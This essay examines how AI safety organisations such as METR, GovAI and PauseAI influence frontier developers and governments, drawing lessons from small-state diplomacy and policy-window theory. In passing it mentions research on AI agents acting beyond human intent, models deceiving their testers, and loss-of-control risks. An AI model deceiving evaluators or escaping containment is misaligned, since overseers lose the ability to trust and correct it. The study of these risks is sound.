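# How AI safety organisations without computing power influence frontier developers and governments

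## Who these organisations are and what they lack

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few governments are in a position to regulate them. A loose collection of non-profits, institutes and campaign groups tries to reduce severe risks from AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its makers can no longer control. These safety organisations do not train frontier models, and they cannot give companies orders or pass laws, but some of their ideas have become company policy or law.

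*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six factions. AI safety organisations belong to the safety faction, which fears catastrophe from advanced AI and wants binding rules for the companies that build it. Gage separates this faction from the AI ethics faction, whose researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes, and from the AI populists, who object to the people who control the technology. The factions sometimes want the same law, but they also compete for the same journalists, officials and donors.

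### Four kinds of organisation

Evaluators test models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their testers. SecureBio measures how much a model helps with laboratory work on dangerous viruses.

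Policy institutes write for decision-makers. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the director says the institute's role is to produce analysis for decision-makers and to train people who can go on to relieve the shortage of expertise in governments and elsewhere. SaferAI, a French non-profit, works on risk management standards and grades developers on how well they manage risk.

A third group works on bills. Encode AI, which began as a youth movement, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy organisation, seek legislative sponsors for a proposal, help with its text, and argue for it in hearings and legislators' offices.

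Other organisations campaign publicly. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter that asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. ControlAI warns legislators and the public about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. PauseAI holds street protests and wants governments to halt frontier training until someone can show that it is safe.

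Few of these organisations do only one kind of work. The Future of Life Institute writes open letters, but its *Financial Statements* for 2025 are on file in the German parliament's lobby register, which suggests that it also lobbies. METR is an evaluator, and it also outlined the kind of company policy that many developers later adopted.

### The asymmetry

The most obvious difference between these organisations and frontier developers is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI models. Less than a decade ago, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out, a university lab could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. An outsider who doubted a company's account of its model could then, at least in principle, build a comparable one to check. No safety organisation can do that with a frontier model now.

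"Without compute" therefore means unable to train such a model, though evaluators regularly run frontier models, usually on access or credits that the developers grant. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes significant use of free tokens from them (tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers meter and bill the use of a model). Anyone can buy access to a model already on sale. For a model still under development, the evaluator depends on the goodwill of the company whose product it is testing, and the company can withdraw access without giving a reason.

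The table compares the finances of three non-profits of different sizes with those of one government body. The non-profits' figures come from the tax filings in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Future Of Life Institute*, and from the *2025 Budget* of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research group. The figures for the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come from the legal research institute LawAI (2026).

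| Organisation | Period | Income | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | ProPublica |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $21.3 million | $17.4 million | ProPublica |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2025 (budget) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million | CLR |
| US CAISI | yearly budget | n/a | about $10 million | LawAI |

The three non-profits together operate on less than $30 million a year. The philosopher Émile Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already put billions of dollars into the leading AI companies. One billion dollars would fund the Future of Life Institute for more than fifty years at its 2024 rate of spending.

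LawAI's comparison is more telling because it concerns pay for researchers, whom both sides need to hire. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a package of €190 million, about seven times what the three non-profits together spend in a year. METR's best-paid employee received $243,560 in 2024, according to ProPublica. The Meta offer overstates the usual gap, because it would probably pay out over several years and most researchers at developers earn nothing like it. Still, a non-profit competing for the same engineers has to find people who will accept much lower pay.

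METR has grown since that filing and now lists 25 technical staff below its leadership, but even ten times its 2024 budget would be less than half of the reported offer. Even within safety politics, large sums can come from a developer. Anthropic's $40 million gift to one political non-profit, recorded by Gage, exceeds the yearly spending of all three groups in the table.

AI safety organisations also lack information that developers have. A developer knows what data went into a model, what its own tests found before release, what went wrong during training and what it plans to build next, while outsiders know only what the company publishes and what they can measure themselves. METR says its whole purpose, early warning, depends on "visibility into AI development", which only developers can grant and only governments can compel. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer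 with access close to an employee's, would narrow the gap.

Safety organisations often know more than governments, however. In GovAI's report, the director's note describes expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, as "uncomfortably scarce" and adds that decision-makers often lack a full picture of their options. GovAI has an interest in that diagnosis, since it trains people who would fill the posts. But the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Union, pays METR for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks, which suggests that the office lacks some of this expertise itself. Safety organisations tend to know less than the companies, but much of their usefulness to officials comes from knowing more than the officials do.

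Finally, safety organisations lack formal authority. They cannot demand a developer's records, order a test, delay a release, impose a fine or vote on a bill. States can do these things or give themselves the power to do them, but the offices they have set up are small. According to LawAI, CAISI, the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute each have a smaller budget than the pay package that Meta reportedly offered. An agency short of staff has reason to welcome outside help, but may lack the people to enforce any rule that results.

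### What they have instead

These organisations have expertise, but it would be of little use without a reputation for using it honestly. A company can dismiss a critic who does not understand the technology more easily than it can dismiss a measurement from a group whose methods its own engineers respect. To protect its reputation, METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, and says it discloses any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

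Freedom to speak is more valuable than it seems. A developer's employees owe it confidentiality and officials speak for their government, but a campaigner can say in public that a company should stop. Evaluators have less of this freedom than campaigners because a developer that dislikes their report can decline to invite them back. They give up some bluntness in exchange for information, which campaigners forgo so that they can speak bluntly. Many quarrels among safety advocates start with this difference.

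They also have time. A company's policy staff and a legislator's aides mostly work on whatever is due next, while an institute can spend a year on a proposal that nobody has asked for. That work becomes useful, if it ever does, in a policy window, a short period when attention, political willingness and a ready proposal coincide. Officials under pressure to act within weeks will seldom design a testing regime from nothing, and they may well use one that already exists.

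Finally, these organisations have ties to people inside companies and governments. Shazeda Ahmed, an ethnographer, and four colleagues studied these ties in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, April 2024). They looked at overlapping circles interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They concluded that the circles had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

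According to a summary of the study by Princeton CITP, the research centre where the team worked, four activities sustain that community. Web forums and career advice bring newcomers in and point them towards jobs. Forecasting gives members a shared view of what is coming and how soon. Safety research gives them problems to work on, and prize competitions draw in people who might not otherwise have tried. Members then take posts across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing voice in debates about AI. A student might meet the ideas in a reading group, join a developer as an engineer, and still read the same forums as a friend who now advises a legislator.

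Ahmed told Hendrix that she had long noticed a tight-knit group whose members were spread across places where they could have influence, and that she wanted to study it when money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried arrived in 2022. She had asked her co-authors what the work would be worth if the community dissolved a year later. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, but the community grew. In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He mentioned the figure in passing and gave no source, but if it is roughly right, they spend more on these fellowships alone than METR spent in total in 2024.

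Ahmed and Metcalf, who are critics of the community, see in these facts a small group steering science and policy towards its own beliefs. A member of the community could accept nearly all of the facts and call them ordinary field-building, which public health and arms control also went through. The disagreement is partly about insularity. Transformer, which is more sympathetic, argues that researchers worried about existential risk shed academia's baggage, and perhaps some of its strengths, by building an intellectual world of their own. Ties of this kind spread shared mistakes as quickly as they bring proposals to people who can use them.

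### Four tactics

Political scientists call such arrangements advocacy networks. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described these as groups of actors bound by "shared values, common discourse, and dense exchanges of information and services" (quoted in Drake 2000, *Lecture Series*). They studied campaigns on issues such as human rights and the environment, and sorted the networks' activities into four tactics, each of which has a counterpart in AI.

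- Information politics means producing credible, usable facts quickly and getting them to the place where they will have most effect. METR's published measurements of what AI agents can do are an example.
- Symbolic politics means using an event, an image or a story to make sense of a distant problem. Protesters did this one Saturday in March when they rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a scene that opens Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.
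- Leverage politics means getting a stronger actor to apply the pressure that a weak one cannot. Encode AI did so when it co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on transparency for frontier developers.
- Accountability politics means holding the powerful to what they have already promised. PauseAI tried it in 2025, when it accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that the company had made at a summit in Seoul.

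In the lecture that Drake reports, Sikkink also said that none of the networks she had studied had begun solely on the internet. Committed activists joined because personal contact had built trust, and email then kept the network going. She thought that traditional lobbying in Washington and meetings between activists and Canadian diplomats had mattered as much to the campaign to ban landmines as one organiser's use of email, which many people credited for the campaign. She was speaking in 2000, before social media. If the point still holds, fellowships and shared workplaces probably do more for the safety organisations than the web forums their community is so fond of, although the forums are much easier to study.

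### What counts as influence

An organisation has influence when an actor decides differently than it would have without the organisation's action. Preventing a company from weakening a policy therefore counts, even though the policy stays the same. Three other things are easy to mistake for influence and easier to achieve.

METR belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency and to a Californian task force on cybersecurity, and it has worked with five large developers. This access gives it chances to change decisions, but a company can invite an evaluator in and still release its model on the day it had planned.

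People in AI safety can attract attention without gaining power over developers. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential in AI come from the safety field. She objects that readers may take their views for expert consensus. Whether or not she is right, a place on the list shows that editors noticed someone, but it doesn't require any developer to change its plans.

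Agreement is the most misleading of the three, because it is recorded in documents. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of American senators published a roadmap for AI policy. It made headlines for its emphasis on innovation, but it also had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, interprets that section as a sign of the safety community's political relevance. That may be right, but senators hear about the risks of AI from many people, including the companies, and might have written the same section if no safety organisation had existed.

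METR's early work on company policies is a more likely case of influence than the senators' roadmap. METR prototyped an approach in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable, and it reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. The proposal came first and the policies resemble it, which no one can show for the roadmap. But the companies had their own reasons to reassure customers and regulators, and might have written something similar anyway. Finding out would take evidence about how they reached the decision.

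## How small states influence great powers

Scholars of international relations have spent more than half a century studying the similar problem of how a country of a few hundred thousand people can get its way with one of several hundred million. They have the same trouble proving influence, but many more cases to learn from. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024) write mostly about states in *The power of the “weak” and international organizations*, but say their approach is equally relevant to non-governmental organisations.

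By one count, only six states have an economy even a tenth the size of America's, and more than three-quarters have one less than a hundredth of its size. Small states have no agreed definition. According to the International Institute for Peace's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026), many people draw the line at ten million inhabitants. Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power*, instead calls a state small when it is dealing with a much stronger one. That definition suits safety organisations better, since METR, for example, is tiny compared with OpenAI but not with the American government's own AI centre.

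### The theory

Robert Keohane reviewed the early literature in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969). He ranked states by their effect on the international system, from "system-determining" great powers down to small states that were "system-ineffectual". He thought a group of such small states could matter only if it was so large that each member had minimal influence within it. But he also held that if Lilliputians could tie up Gulliver, or get him to fight for them, they deserved as much study as the giant.

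Keohane's ranking cannot explain why a weak state sometimes wins a particular dispute. Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* argues that it is misleading to think of power mainly as military strength, because the outcome of bargaining between unequal states also depends on how committed each side is, how far each can achieve the result it wants on its own, and what alternatives each has if the talks fail. A state that does well on these counts has issue-specific power, even if its total resources (its "aggregate structural power") are meagre. For example, a fishing nation may care far more about cod than the naval power it is arguing with, and be willing to put up with much more for it.

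Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017) conclude in *Small State Foreign Policy* that small states have to choose which issues to pursue. Luxembourg concentrates on the rules that affect its banks and leaves most security policy to its larger partners. The Baltic states do roughly the reverse, because they border Russia. A small state can give way on dozens of matters it barely cares about in exchange for what it wants on two or three. Its silence on the rest may reflect "rational disinterest" rather than weakness.

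Christine Ingebritsen added reputation to the list of assets. She described the Scandinavian countries as norm entrepreneurs, which promote a new standard of behaviour until others accept it, and credited them with an outsize role in norms on the environment and the peaceful settlement of conflicts. Other governments listened partly because these countries had a good record at home and threatened nobody. Norms change slowly, and Long points out that a small state trying to change one usually aims to influence the general climate for later decisions rather than any single decision.

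A vote or a seat is of little use to a delegation that has not read the negotiating papers. Diana Panke studied how small states take part in European Union negotiations and found that some were much more active than others. The most active had belonged to the Union longest, had held its rotating presidency and had high-quality civil services. Their enthusiasm for European integration made no noticeable difference. Small delegations also compensate for their size by coordinating with their region or working with one big member on a particular issue. Klock and Castro (2022) examine how smaller and poorer countries sometimes add people from outside government to their delegations in environmental negotiations.

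Long's contribution was to sort all this by where the power comes from. He distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of power | Source | How a small state uses it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Something the state itself has, such as oil, a canal or a reputation | Grants it or threatens to withhold it | Worth only as much as others need it at the time |
| Derivative | A relationship with a great power | Lobbies, reframes the issue or threatens to change sides | The great power decides what happens in the end |
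| Collective | Relationships with other small and middling states | Votes together, sets agendas, builds institutions | A great power will probably override it when fundamental interests are at stake |

Panama's control of its canal is intrinsic power, and so is Taiwan's position in advanced chips. Snidal and colleagues describe how Taiwan's government deliberately used that position to make stronger states dependent on it. But an asset gives no one power until somebody uses it. For decades, British and American companies got more power from Middle Eastern oil than the states where it was found.

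Long argues that a small state that seems to have no power of its own can derive it from its relationship with a great power. Portugal, for instance, used its standing with parts of the American military to get things it wanted from the rest of the American government. Long admits that derivative power is the hardest of the three types to prove, because a scholar has to show that the great power would have acted differently if the small state had not tried to influence it.

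### Four campaigns

Iceland had some 220,000 people in the mid-1970s, and its economy depended largely on fish. Between 1958 and 1975 it extended its exclusive fishing zone from 4 nautical miles to 12, then 50, then 200, and each time British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit under naval protection. In these Cod Wars, Iceland's coastguard cut the trawlers' nets, but its main asset was its position in the North Atlantic, where NATO needed the Keflavík air base to watch Soviet submarines. Thorhallsson and Steinsson call Iceland a wavering ally that used its strategic importance as leverage against Britain, West Germany and Belgium. Iceland hinted that it might close the base or leave NATO, and relied on other members, rather than a coalition in the usual sense, to press Britain to settle.

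Iceland refused to argue its fishing dispute in court, which goes against most advice to weak states. Britain and West Germany had taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In 1974 the court ruled that Iceland could not exclude British boats from its 50-mile zone on its own authority. Iceland ignored the ruling, extended the zone to 200 miles the next year, and in June 1976 obtained an agreement that let 24 British trawlers in for six months and gave British boats no right to fish there after that.

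Iceland had not won the legal argument, and each settlement required it to tolerate foreign boats for a while. It might also have got the same result later anyway, since governments negotiating a new law of the sea were already moving towards 200-mile zones. Britain declared its own from January 1977.

Malta helped start those negotiations. In November 1967, three years after independence, its ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, told the General Assembly that the deep seabed should be the "common heritage of mankind", owned by no state and used for everyone's benefit. Malta could not mine or police the ocean floor, but Pardo had technical knowledge and good timing. Companies and navies had begun to take an interest in the seabed, but few governments had worked out what they wanted. According to Long, weak states do well in this situation because they can help others define their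 interests before those interests are settled.

The forum also suited him because every member of the Assembly has one vote. Newly independent countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America saw a chance to share the revenue and formed most of his coalition. In 1970 the Assembly adopted the principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. In 1982 a conference that had opened in 1973 produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which set up an authority in Jamaica to manage mining in the international part of the seabed.

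That part of the seabed was smaller than Pardo had hoped, because the same convention gave coastal states economic rights out to 200 miles. The United States refused to sign, largely because of the mining rules. Industrial countries renegotiated those rules in 1994, just before the convention came into force, and dropped the duty to transfer mining technology to poorer states. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law for mining in international waters. Malta's influence on the agenda is unusually clear, since the proposal has a date and an author, but it has had much less influence on what great powers do on the seabed.

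The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, used its members' vulnerability to gain influence. Rising seas threaten some of them with extinction, which gives them a moral claim that no large emitter can match. The island states were short of people, and many small states have no diplomatic mission in the countries that host important international bodies, according to The Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*. They therefore worked together in New York through the alliance. They also built a shared pool of technical and legal advice with non-profit organisations. Snidal and colleagues relate that their arguments rested on principles rich countries had already accepted, such as the rule that polluters should pay.

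The Alliance of Small Island States wanted governments to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. It pursued this goal through the UN climate talks, which work by consensus, but in 2009 the Copenhagen summit settled on 2°C and promised only to review the lower figure. The review supported the alliance's case in 2015, when it concluded that 2°C could not be treated as a safe level. At the Paris summit that December, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, assembled a "high ambition" coalition that included the European Union and eventually the United States. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming well below 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C.

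The island states did not get compensation, and the decision that accompanied the agreement rules out using the agreement's article on climate damage as a basis for liability. Each country also sets its own emissions target, and together the targets are not enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. The World Meteorological Organization put average warming in 2024 at about 1.55°C, although a single year above 1.5°C does not mean that the long-term limit has been breached. In 2017, Long had already called the alliance's success partial.

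Vanuatu's campaign began in 2019 with a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific who had no official position. They started asking governments to seek the ICJ's opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. The students could not put the question to the court themselves, but any member of the UN General Assembly can propose that the Assembly do so. Vanuatu, with around 300,000 people, took up the idea in 2021. It gathered a core group of 18 countries from several regions to draft the question, and the resolution had 132 co-sponsors by the time the Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023.

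In July 2025 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states have duties to protect the climate under both general international law and the climate treaties, that a state that breaches these duties can be required to make reparation, and that 1.5°C is now the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The island states had secured only a partial commitment to that goal in 2015, and the opinion strengthened it ten years later in a different forum. But the opinion is advisory. It doesn't hold any particular state responsible or award compensation, and a country that wants reparation must still prove a sufficient causal link between another state's conduct and its own losses.

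Palau had proposed the same idea in 2011 but never got it to a vote. Vanuatu gathered a much wider group of sponsors and asked a question that accused nobody by name. Its campaign also came after the Paris Agreement, when governments had already agreed in principle to most of what the court would consider. Nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered, but Palau was just as vulnerable and had the same right to propose a resolution, so neither of those factors can explain why only Vanuatu succeeded.

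### Small states and AI

Small states have begun to use the same methods on AI, and Singapore is the most active. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, a loose group at the United Nations that had grown to 108 members when Long published *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022). Governments choose to join, so membership is a rough sign that they see their countries as small. Members share few interests beyond those related to their size, and they use the forum mainly to exchange information and find partners.

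In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda used the Digital Forum of Small States to launch an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which collects members' experience of developing AI, governing it and dealing with its effects on society. The playbook gives governments that cannot afford an AI ministry something to build on. It does not bind those governments or the companies whose models their countries use.

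Rwanda brings a different skill to the partnership. Long uses Rwanda as his example of a poor country that kept control of its relations with aid donors, partly by shaping the story they told about it. He contrasts it with Zambia, where donors were "running the show", a phrase quoted in Leiden University's *Featured review*.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from American developers and Chinese universities. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides safety research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of systems after deployment. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was on the planning committee. Singapore can attract both Americans and Chinese, which would have been harder for organisers based in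 Washington or Beijing, or for a non-profit on its own.

A shared list of research topics is a modest result. It doesn't require any developer to spend money or delay a model, which is probably why staff from competing companies could sign it. But a safety researcher in either country can show it to a sceptical employer, and it maintains contact between people who might need each other later.

### Rules of action for safety organisations

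For an AI safety organisation, building intrinsic power means specialising. It should become the best source of something that a developer or government needs, and accept that it will have little say on most other questions. METR's measurements of what AI agents can do are the obvious example. An organisation can test whether it has such an asset by asking what would happen if it stopped supplying it. The world's carmakers would notice within weeks if they lost Taiwan's chips, whereas the loss of a policy institute's newsletter would disappoint some readers but have little other effect.

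Derivative power means borrowing a strong actor's authority. Encode AI borrowed a legislature's when it co-sponsored California's SB 53. Organisations could also work through government agencies. Thorhallsson and Steinsson describe how small members of the European Union get close to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. A small state often has one official who knows a whole policy file and can make decisions about it, which lets the Commission deal with that state quickly. Small states also need the Commission's expertise, whereas large ones tend to confront it. Similarly, a government AI agency short of engineers might value an organisation that answers its questions the same day.

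Long warns that a small state which acts through a great power has less control over the result. Similarly, a legislator who adopts an organisation's bill can trade away the clause the organisation cared about most. The relationship can also make the weaker side dependent, which is why writers going back to Machiavelli have advised small states against allying with much stronger ones.

Small states gain collective power by acting together, which suggests that AI safety organisations should pool their influence, preferably on one issue at a time. Long observes that a group of small states holds together more easily on a single question than across a broad agenda. This is particularly relevant to the factions around AI safety, which have little in common except occasional support for the same law. The island states' alliance also combined its members' votes and moral claim with the non-profits'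 lawyers and scientists.

Small states such as Malta and Vanuatu also prefer forums with rules. Rules set when a weak party may speak, who has to answer and what counts as a decision. Small states favour rules even when great powers wrote them, because the alternative is usually private pressure. For a safety organisation, the nearest equivalents to these forums are legislative hearings, public consultations, standards committees and courts. A private meeting with a developer may be friendlier, but the developer sets the agenda and decides whether there will be another.

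Rules do not stop large states from pressuring small ones. Large states have threatened to restrict access to their markets to stop weaker states from bringing trade complaints, and Snidal and colleagues describe small countries that skip UN votes to avoid offending either of two rival powers. Safety organisations that depend on a developer for access may likewise stay silent about that developer during consultations.

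### Where the comparison breaks down

Vanuatu's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as India's, whereas METR has no vote in any body on whether OpenAI releases a model. The law students had the idea and the legal argument two years before any government acted, but could do nothing with them until a state agreed to sponsor the proposal. Safety organisations are in the students' position far more often than in Vanuatu's. They can sometimes sue, or testify if a committee invites them, but they nearly always need someone else to take the formal step.

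States also have territory, which can be hard to replace. For much of the Cold War, NATO had no good substitute for Iceland, whereas a developer that dislikes an evaluator can hire another one or do the testing itself. On Habeeb's three criteria, a safety organisation may well be more committed than the developer to a particular safety test, but it has almost no control over the outcome and the developer has better alternatives. If a law required developers to have their models tested by an outsider, refusing would no longer be an alternative. Evaluators therefore have reason to care about legislation even if they never lobby for it.

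Small states are also more permanent than non-profits. Iceland's dispute lasted from 1958 to 1976, the island states' alliance took 25 years to reach the Paris Agreement, and Malta's proposal took 27 years to become a treaty in force. Today's norms against conquest mean that a small state can lose an argument and survive to resume it. A non-profit that loses its main donor can close within a year, and the companies it hopes to influence may replace their whole range of models several times before a campaign like Malta's produces a declaration.

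Organisations have some advantages over small states. They can decide faster, although Thorhallsson and Steinsson list speed and informality as advantages of small states too. An organisation that makes no progress with one developer can also try a competitor, a state legislature or the developer's large customers, whereas Iceland had to deal with Britain.

The most unusual advantage of AI safety organisations is that they can recruit from within the companies and governments they want to influence. Small states attempt milder versions of this. The Nordic countries have placed many of their nationals in senior UN posts, and Norway and the Gulf states have worked to influence American think tanks. But no country can expect its own citizens to staff a rival's defence ministry. AI safety organisations already have friends inside frontier developers. Many of the organisations' own staff are also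 citizens of the country that they want to regulate AI, so they can write to their representatives as constituents, which a small state's diplomats cannot do. Sympathisers who join a developer may, however, adopt the company's views instead of changing them.

Specialising transfers best from small states to AI safety organisations, because it requires neither a vote nor statehood. Borrowing authority matters even more to organisations than to states, because they have so little of their own. Pooling weight works differently for organisations. The 132 co-sponsors mattered because each was a government with a vote, whereas an open letter signed by 132 non-profits mostly shows opinion. A coalition of organisations gains more from a member that can do something new, such as reach nurses or draft statutes, than from another signature. Forums with rules are preferable only if the organisation has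 standing there or can find a sponsor that does, and Iceland's case shows that an actor with a strong enough bargaining position may do better outside them.

### How much the successes prove

All of these lessons come from a sample biased towards success. Scholars who want to show that small states matter look for cases where they did, and nobody keeps a list of proposals that failed in committee. Long concedes in his 2017 article that his examples may be anecdotal. His later book does better by pairing each success in security and economics with a failure on the same continent: Djibouti with Gabon, Bolivia with Paraguay, Malaysia with Myanmar. The India's World review of the book, *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, praises that balance but still finds him optimistic and thinks he does not fully reckon with economic dependence. Even eight pairs can only suggest why some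 small states succeed and others fail, and they cannot show how often such campaigns succeed, whether by small states or non-profits.

Winning agreement is also easier than getting great powers to comply with it. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, challenged United States restrictions on internet gambling at the World Trade Organization and won at every level. In 2007 arbitrators authorised it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States could easily ignore that sum and kept its market closed to Antiguan gambling sites. Small and medium-sized states likewise secured the creation of the International Criminal Court over the objections of larger ones, but nearly two-thirds of people live in countries that have not joined it. Safety organisations should expect a similar gap between agreement and compliance when a developer signs a commitment. Signing requires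 little of the company at the time, but the commitment is still worth having because critics can hold the company to it later.

Small states do not often win when a great power believes something fundamental is at stake, and both the American government and the leading companies talk about frontier AI in those terms. What a safety organisation asks for therefore matters. Long suggests in his book that a small state first ask three things about the great power: how far its present policy is from what the small state wants, how much its decision-makers care about the issue, and whether they agree with each other.

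Safety organisations can use these methods unchanged, because none of them requires a vote or an army. If a developer's managers disagree about how much outside testing to allow, an evaluator with a workable plan may strengthen the side that wants more. But if the managers all consider a release date vital, a request to postpone it will probably fail, no matter how many organisations sign it.

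## Choosing a decision to influence and a stance towards the companies

People at frontier developers and in legislatures affect AI safety through specific decisions. For example, a manager decides whether to release a model in March, and a committee decides whether a reporting rule covers models that a company uses only internally. An organisation with a few dozen staff can work on only a handful of such decisions in a year, and choosing poorly can waste most of that year.

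### From a goal to a decision

It helps if the organisation names one decision, finds out who will make it and by when, and works out what that person needs or fears before picking a method. Organisations can easily start with the method instead, since a group that is good at writing reports will tend to notice the decisions that a report might change.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could stop the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work. The order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its case again.

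An organisation that thought this too weak could attack the whole bill, or it could focus on one decision, the length of the 45-day limit. The bill's sponsor sets the limit before introducing the bill, and committee members can change it at markup, the session where they amend the bill. A sponsor who needs the companies' support will resist a tougher clause, but may also fear having to explain after an accident why the order had lapsed. The organisation could then offer a replacement clause and a former official willing to defend it.

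Company decisions are harder to find than legislative ones, because legislatures publish their calendars. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. As the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company had seen the November date. Outsiders therefore could not have known there was a decision to influence. Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange that month may help a little, because listed companies must tell investors about serious risks. Its filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

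It is easier to learn what executives fear. Wiblin thinks companies fear that their own staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a similar story from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to look like a good fit. But if the story is even partly true, twenty doctoral students who ask about outside testing in their job interviews could achieve more than a letter to the chief executive.

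Executives also fear their competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A request that would bind every developer equally is therefore easier to grant than one that would slow down a single company.

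### Which levers are available

A 2025 forum post lists 15 levers for influencing frontier developers. Its author thought about the list for a day, warned that it might be incomplete, and did not measure how effective any lever was. The table regroups the levers by who can use them.

| Who can use the lever | Levers |
|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Build tools for the companies; collaborate with them, for instance as a tester; convince their staff with evidence; spread ideas; set social expectations; change who applies to work there |
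| The organisation, with someone else's help | Join the companies (individuals have to take the jobs); regulate them (legislators); sue them (people they have harmed); set standards (standards bodies) |
| Only those with capital or a large business | Invest in the companies; sell to them; buy from them; compete with them; insure them |

A charitable foundation could once afford to buy influence over a frontier developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. By 2025 investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and $30 million would no longer buy comparable influence. Anyone can now buy a share in Anthropic, but a few shares bring hardly any votes. Suppliers have far more leverage, because a developer cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips. Insurers could demand safety certificates before covering a developer, although this would only work for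 accidents with survivors who could make a claim.

An organisation can still approach the people who hold these levers, for example by giving an insurer a testing standard to require. That takes longer and requires another person's agreement. An organisation needs less permission to use the levers in the first row, but most of them work only if the decision-maker already cares about evidence, reputation or recruitment.

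### Waiting for an opening

Even a well-chosen lever has little effect while nobody is prepared to reconsider the decision. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about US federal health and transport policy to try to explain when officials become willing to do so. He described three streams that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often after a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the proposal stream, specialists spend years circulating and revising ideas. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

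A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift, and it may close within months. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, use that time to present a proposal they already have as a solution to the current problem.

In 2023 the streams only partly met. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had made AI a problem that governments wanted to be seen addressing. The politics were also favourable. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held a summit on AI safety in November. But there were few detailed proposals for frontier models. The European Union was an exception because it had been negotiating a general AI law since 2021, and safety advocates could press for that law to include rules on general-purpose models.

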